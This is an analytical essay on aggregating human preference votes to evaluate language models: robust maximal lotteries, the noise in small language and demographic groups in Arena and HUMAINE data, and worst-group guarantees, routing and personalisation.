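Khalaf and colleagues used the 2025 Arena release from which Moondra and colleagues built their portfolios. They kept 37,109 votes, covering 23 models and the four most common languages. The aggregate rule, the maximal lottery on the pooled votes, gave 100% of the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery gave 36% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% to DeepSeek R1, 27% to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 7% to Claude Opus 4.

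The last two columns give win rates against the hardest rival in each language.

| Language | Votes | Average votes per pair of models | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Robust mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26,172 | 103 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 3,530 | 14 | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The mix raises the worst-group guarantee from 28.6% to 43.9% but lowers results in English and Polish by about four percentage points. At the paper's prices, a million input tokens (pieces of text) cost about $1.60 with the mix and $1.25 with Gemini. Opus 4 answers 7% of the questions but accounts for more than 60% of the mix's cost. An evaluator can add a cost limit to the calculation, which then finds the best guarantee within that budget.

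These models are now out of date. By September 2026, LMArena was adding GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 to its leaderboards. The study is still a useful test of the method.

### How much of the gain is noise

The Russian figure of 28.57% equals 4 wins out of 14, and 14 is the average number of Russian votes per pair. If it does come from 14 votes, its margin of error is about ±24 points. The English figure of 48.70% equals 56 wins out of the 115 English votes between Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini, so Gemini lost in English by only three votes.

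Judging a model by its result against the hardest of 22 rivals makes the problem worse. Khalaf and colleagues steadied small samples with Laplace smoothing, which in effect adds one win for each side. Even with that correction, if Russian speakers liked all 23 models equally and cast 14 votes on each pair, a model's lowest observed win rate would average about 28%. Gemini was better than most of its rivals, so chance alone would probably not push its lowest win rate quite that low, but luck could explain a large part of the shortfall.

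A mix looks better on this measure even if it is no better, because its win rate against a rival is an average over four models and some of the random errors cancel. In the same imaginary population, where people have no preference, a mix with the robust lottery's probabilities would have a lowest observed win rate of about 38%, an apparent ten-point improvement in the guarantee. The gain measured on the real votes looks larger still because the probabilities were chosen to do well on those same votes.

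Khalaf and colleagues partly addressed this by computing the lotteries from 80% of the votes and testing them on the other 20%, with 200 resamples. On the new votes, the robust lottery still did better in the worst group and slightly worse in the best groups. Between the old and new votes, performance on the whole population fell by about six points for the maximal lottery and two for the robust one. But the paper shows the groups' results only on a graph. A fifth of the Russian votes is also only about three per pair, and if the test picks the hardest rival again from those few votes, the mix keeps its built-in advantage. A fairer test would use the old votes to identify the hardest rival in each language and the new ones to measure the result against it.

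The paper's other evidence of disagreement, a list of the five pairs of models on which language groups most often preferred different models, has the same weakness. In the top pair, Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10) voters preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash, while English voters (54) preferred Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning. The measure also counts only which model won in each language, so a 51–49 split has the same effect as 90–10.

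The method protects small groups to a degree set by ρ, the share of the total weight that may move from some groups to others. At 0, the result is the maximal lottery, and at 1, any group could make up the whole population. In the three-model example, a ρ of 0.1 allows the pool to be between 50% and 70% English. Model 1 never loses to model 3 in that range, so it remains the choice.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for setting ρ from the number of votes and groups. For the Arena data, it gives about 0.02 at 95% confidence, so random error in the languages' shares justifies almost no hedging. The four-model mix comes from setting ρ to 1, a choice to protect every language regardless of its size. The formula also treats each group's win rates as known exactly, although in these data they are much less certain than the groups' shares.

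### The test on HUMAINE votes

From HUMAINE, Khalaf and colleagues took 15 models. They ran the method once with four ethnic groups and once with four political groups.

| Ethnic group | Votes | Political group | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 14,266 | Democrat | 3,740 |
| Black | 4,134 | Labour | 3,594 |
| Asian | 3,359 | Republican | 2,998 |
| Mixed | 1,392 | Independent | 2,826 |

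In both cases, the worst group's win rate on new votes rose as ρ increased, and the lottery shifted probability from the overall favourite to more models. The paper plots these results with standard errors but doesn't give the worst-group percentages, so the size of the gain is much less clear than for Arena.

The groups are small here too. With 105 pairs of models, the mixed group averages 13 votes per pair and the political groups 27 to 36. Khalaf and colleagues also seem to have counted each person's five judgements on a HUMAINE comparison as separate votes, which brings the full dataset to 174,000 votes, although those judgements are far from independent.

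*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* analyzed the same project using partial pooling and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro led in nearly every group, so it is doubtful that ethnic or political groups really needed different models. Age would have been a better test because it produced the largest differences in HUMAINE's rankings. The data include age, but Khalaf and colleagues report no results by age.

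### Why one win rate cannot certify every group

The case for looking at groups separately does not depend on these noisy results. It follows from arithmetic:

1. A pooled win rate is a weighted average of the subgroup win rates.
2. Certifying a model for every group means showing that every subgroup win rate reaches some standard, such as 50%.
3. In a pool that is 60% English, subgroup win rates of 56% and 56% give a pooled rate of 56%. So do 80% among English speakers and 20% among Spanish speakers.
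4. Win rates of 56% and 56% meet the standard. Win rates of 80% and 20% do not.
5. Therefore a pooled win rate of 56% cannot show that the model meets the standard in every group.

The third premise fails when the pooled rate is very high. If a group casts a share s of the votes, its win rate is lowest when everyone else always votes for the model. Even then it must be at least 50% if:

pooled win rate ≥ 1 − s/2

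To guarantee that a model won at least half the votes of a group casting 40% of the total, its pooled win rate would have to be 80%. For a group casting 5%, it would have to be 97.5%. OpenAI's 85% for InstructGPT over GPT-3 was therefore high enough, apart from sampling error, to guarantee this for any group that cast at least 30% of the votes. Leading models now win 51% to 55% against one another, which guarantees it only for a group that cast nearly all the votes.

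An evaluator could also reject the second premise and ask only that a model do well on average. That is a reasonable aim for some products, but the evaluator can then no longer claim to have checked every group.

The pooled choice is safe for everybody in one case, when no rival beats it in any group. Changing the groups' shares then cannot make it lose, and the robust lottery can give it a probability of 100%, with the full guarantee of 50%. Khalaf and colleagues call such a model a robust Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century French mathematician. Model 1 would be one if Spanish speakers preferred it to model 3 even slightly. The evaluator still has to check each group's results, because the pooled win rate doesn't show whether a model loses in any of them.

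### Majority, average welfare and the worst group

If no model wins in every group, someone has to decide what counts as the best choice. In an invented example, group 1 is 60% of the population and group 2 is 40%. The groups give three models the following scores out of 100, and they always vote for the model they score higher.

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Standard that favours it |
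| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 80 | 20 | 56 | Majority |
| Model Y | 70 | 50 | 62 | Average welfare |
| Model Z | 55 | 55 | 55 | Worst group, judged by ratings |
| Half X, half Z | 67.5 | 37.5 | 55.5 | Worst group, judged by votes |

The best argument for majority rule is that it treats every vote equally and needs only votes, so nobody has to name groups or compare one person's rating of 70 with another's. It suits a product that people can easily replace if they dislike it.

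Halpern and colleagues show that, with complete data, a Bradley–Terry ranking orders candidates by their average win rate against rivals, like the Borda count in elections. It can therefore place a candidate above one that a majority prefers. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%, so B ranks first.

Average welfare takes account of how much people care. Group 1 loses ten points if it gets Y instead of X, and group 2 gains 30. This standard is attractive when a choice is minor for most people and serious for a few. But we can't calculate average welfare from votes alone. If group 2 rated Y at 21 instead of 50, every vote would be the same, yet X would have the highest average. Ratings can help, though PRISM's slider showed how differently people use a scale.

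An evaluator who cares about average welfare but has only votes can limit the possible welfare loss by choosing a suitable rule for combining them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares rules by how much welfare they could lose in the worst case, and finds that maximal lotteries have the best possible bound. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, Bradley–Terry methods can do at least about twice as badly when voters very reliably pick what they prefer. The result concerns training a model on people's choices between answers, but the problem of combining votes is the same.

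The case for the worst-group standard is strongest when people cannot leave a service, such as a hospital's only chatbot, because a patient it serves badly gains nothing from other patients' satisfaction. The standard also makes sense when nobody knows who the future users will be. An evaluator applying it to PRISM's panel experiment would have noticed that the white panels' choices left non-white participants worse off.

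In the last row of the table, group 1 always prefers X and group 2 always prefers Z, so the robust lottery splits the probability between them and guarantees 25% in each group. Both groups would rate Y higher than that mix, but the lottery is calculated only from which model people prefer, not by how much. Evaluators who want to protect the worst-off group should also ask how satisfied people are.

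### Who chooses the groups

An evaluator can reduce the noise in small groups by testing fewer models. Measuring every pair among 23 models to within 5 points takes about 100,000 votes per group. Measuring every pair among five finalists takes 4,000 votes, slightly more than the number of Russian votes in the Arena data.

Choosing the groups is harder. Dividing Spanish speakers into Spaniards and Mexicans can lower the guarantee but never raise it, so an evaluator can make a product look safer by using broader groups. When ρ is 1, a group's size makes no difference. If Spanish speakers were 1% of the users in the three-model example, a third of everyone's questions would still go to model 2. The evaluator should name the groups before seeing the votes, explain why each needs protection, and publish the results at several values of ρ.

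In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) try to avoid naming groups. They imagine a population in which 60% of people rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. They also construct a second population, with ten equally common rankings, that gives the same result for every pair of models. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top in both populations. Those are the three models that 40% of the first population like least, while in the second population they include everyone's favourite.

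Haghtalab and colleagues would reject that shortlist. They call a shortlist of k models stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to everything on it. Here 40% of users prefer f, which exceeds the 33% limit for three models. To find such groups, a site has to ask each person about several pairs, because one vote per person cannot distinguish the two populations. Their method is only proven to keep the share within about 16 times the limit, which is no constraint on shortlists of 16 models or fewer, but it did much better in simulations based on Arena data.

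### Random models, routing and personalisation

Most people would not want a chatbot whose model changes at random from one question to the next. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes a remark about political elections that "nothing could be fairer" than such a lottery, but that public opinion must first be consulted. The lay summary of *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* takes a more practical view and treats the result as a small set of complementary models. A company could let its customers choose from that set. The worst-group guarantee would no longer apply, since it depends on the lottery's exact probabilities, but customers who know what they like might do better than the guaranteed level.

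A company could also assign each customer one model permanently, in the lottery's proportions. That would avoid the inconsistency and keep the guarantee for each group on average. It would not protect individuals, since some Spanish speakers would always get the model that suits them least.

Routing, which sends different questions to different models, can do better than any single mix. In the three-model example, English speakers could always get model 1, and Spanish speakers could get each model a third of the time. This would raise both groups' guarantee from 40% to 50%. In the Arena data, the best choice for Polish alone was OpenAI's o3, which is not in the robust mix. For Russian alone, it was a mix of seven models, with less than 3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 14 votes per pair, much of that mix probably reflects noise, so routing needs more data from each group than a shared choice does.

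Researchers are working on finer divisions than language. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same Arena release and accounts for the conversation, its language, the type of task and whether it involves code. But it keeps only 16 models, so that each pair has enough votes, and combines all languages except English, Polish, Russian and Chinese into one category. Arabic and Portuguese speakers would therefore share a category, even though the system is meant to treat contexts separately.

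Personalisation adapts a model to each user, so no one has to name groups. But Halpern and colleagues warn that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. The benefit may also be small, as it was in PRISM-X.

Routing works best when the system can identify which group a question comes from. A prompt's language is obvious, but a chatbot usually has no information about a user's ethnicity or politics, and many people would object if it guessed. For groups defined by those traits, a company has to find a model or a mix of models that serves everyone acceptably, and it needs separate results for each group to check whether it has.
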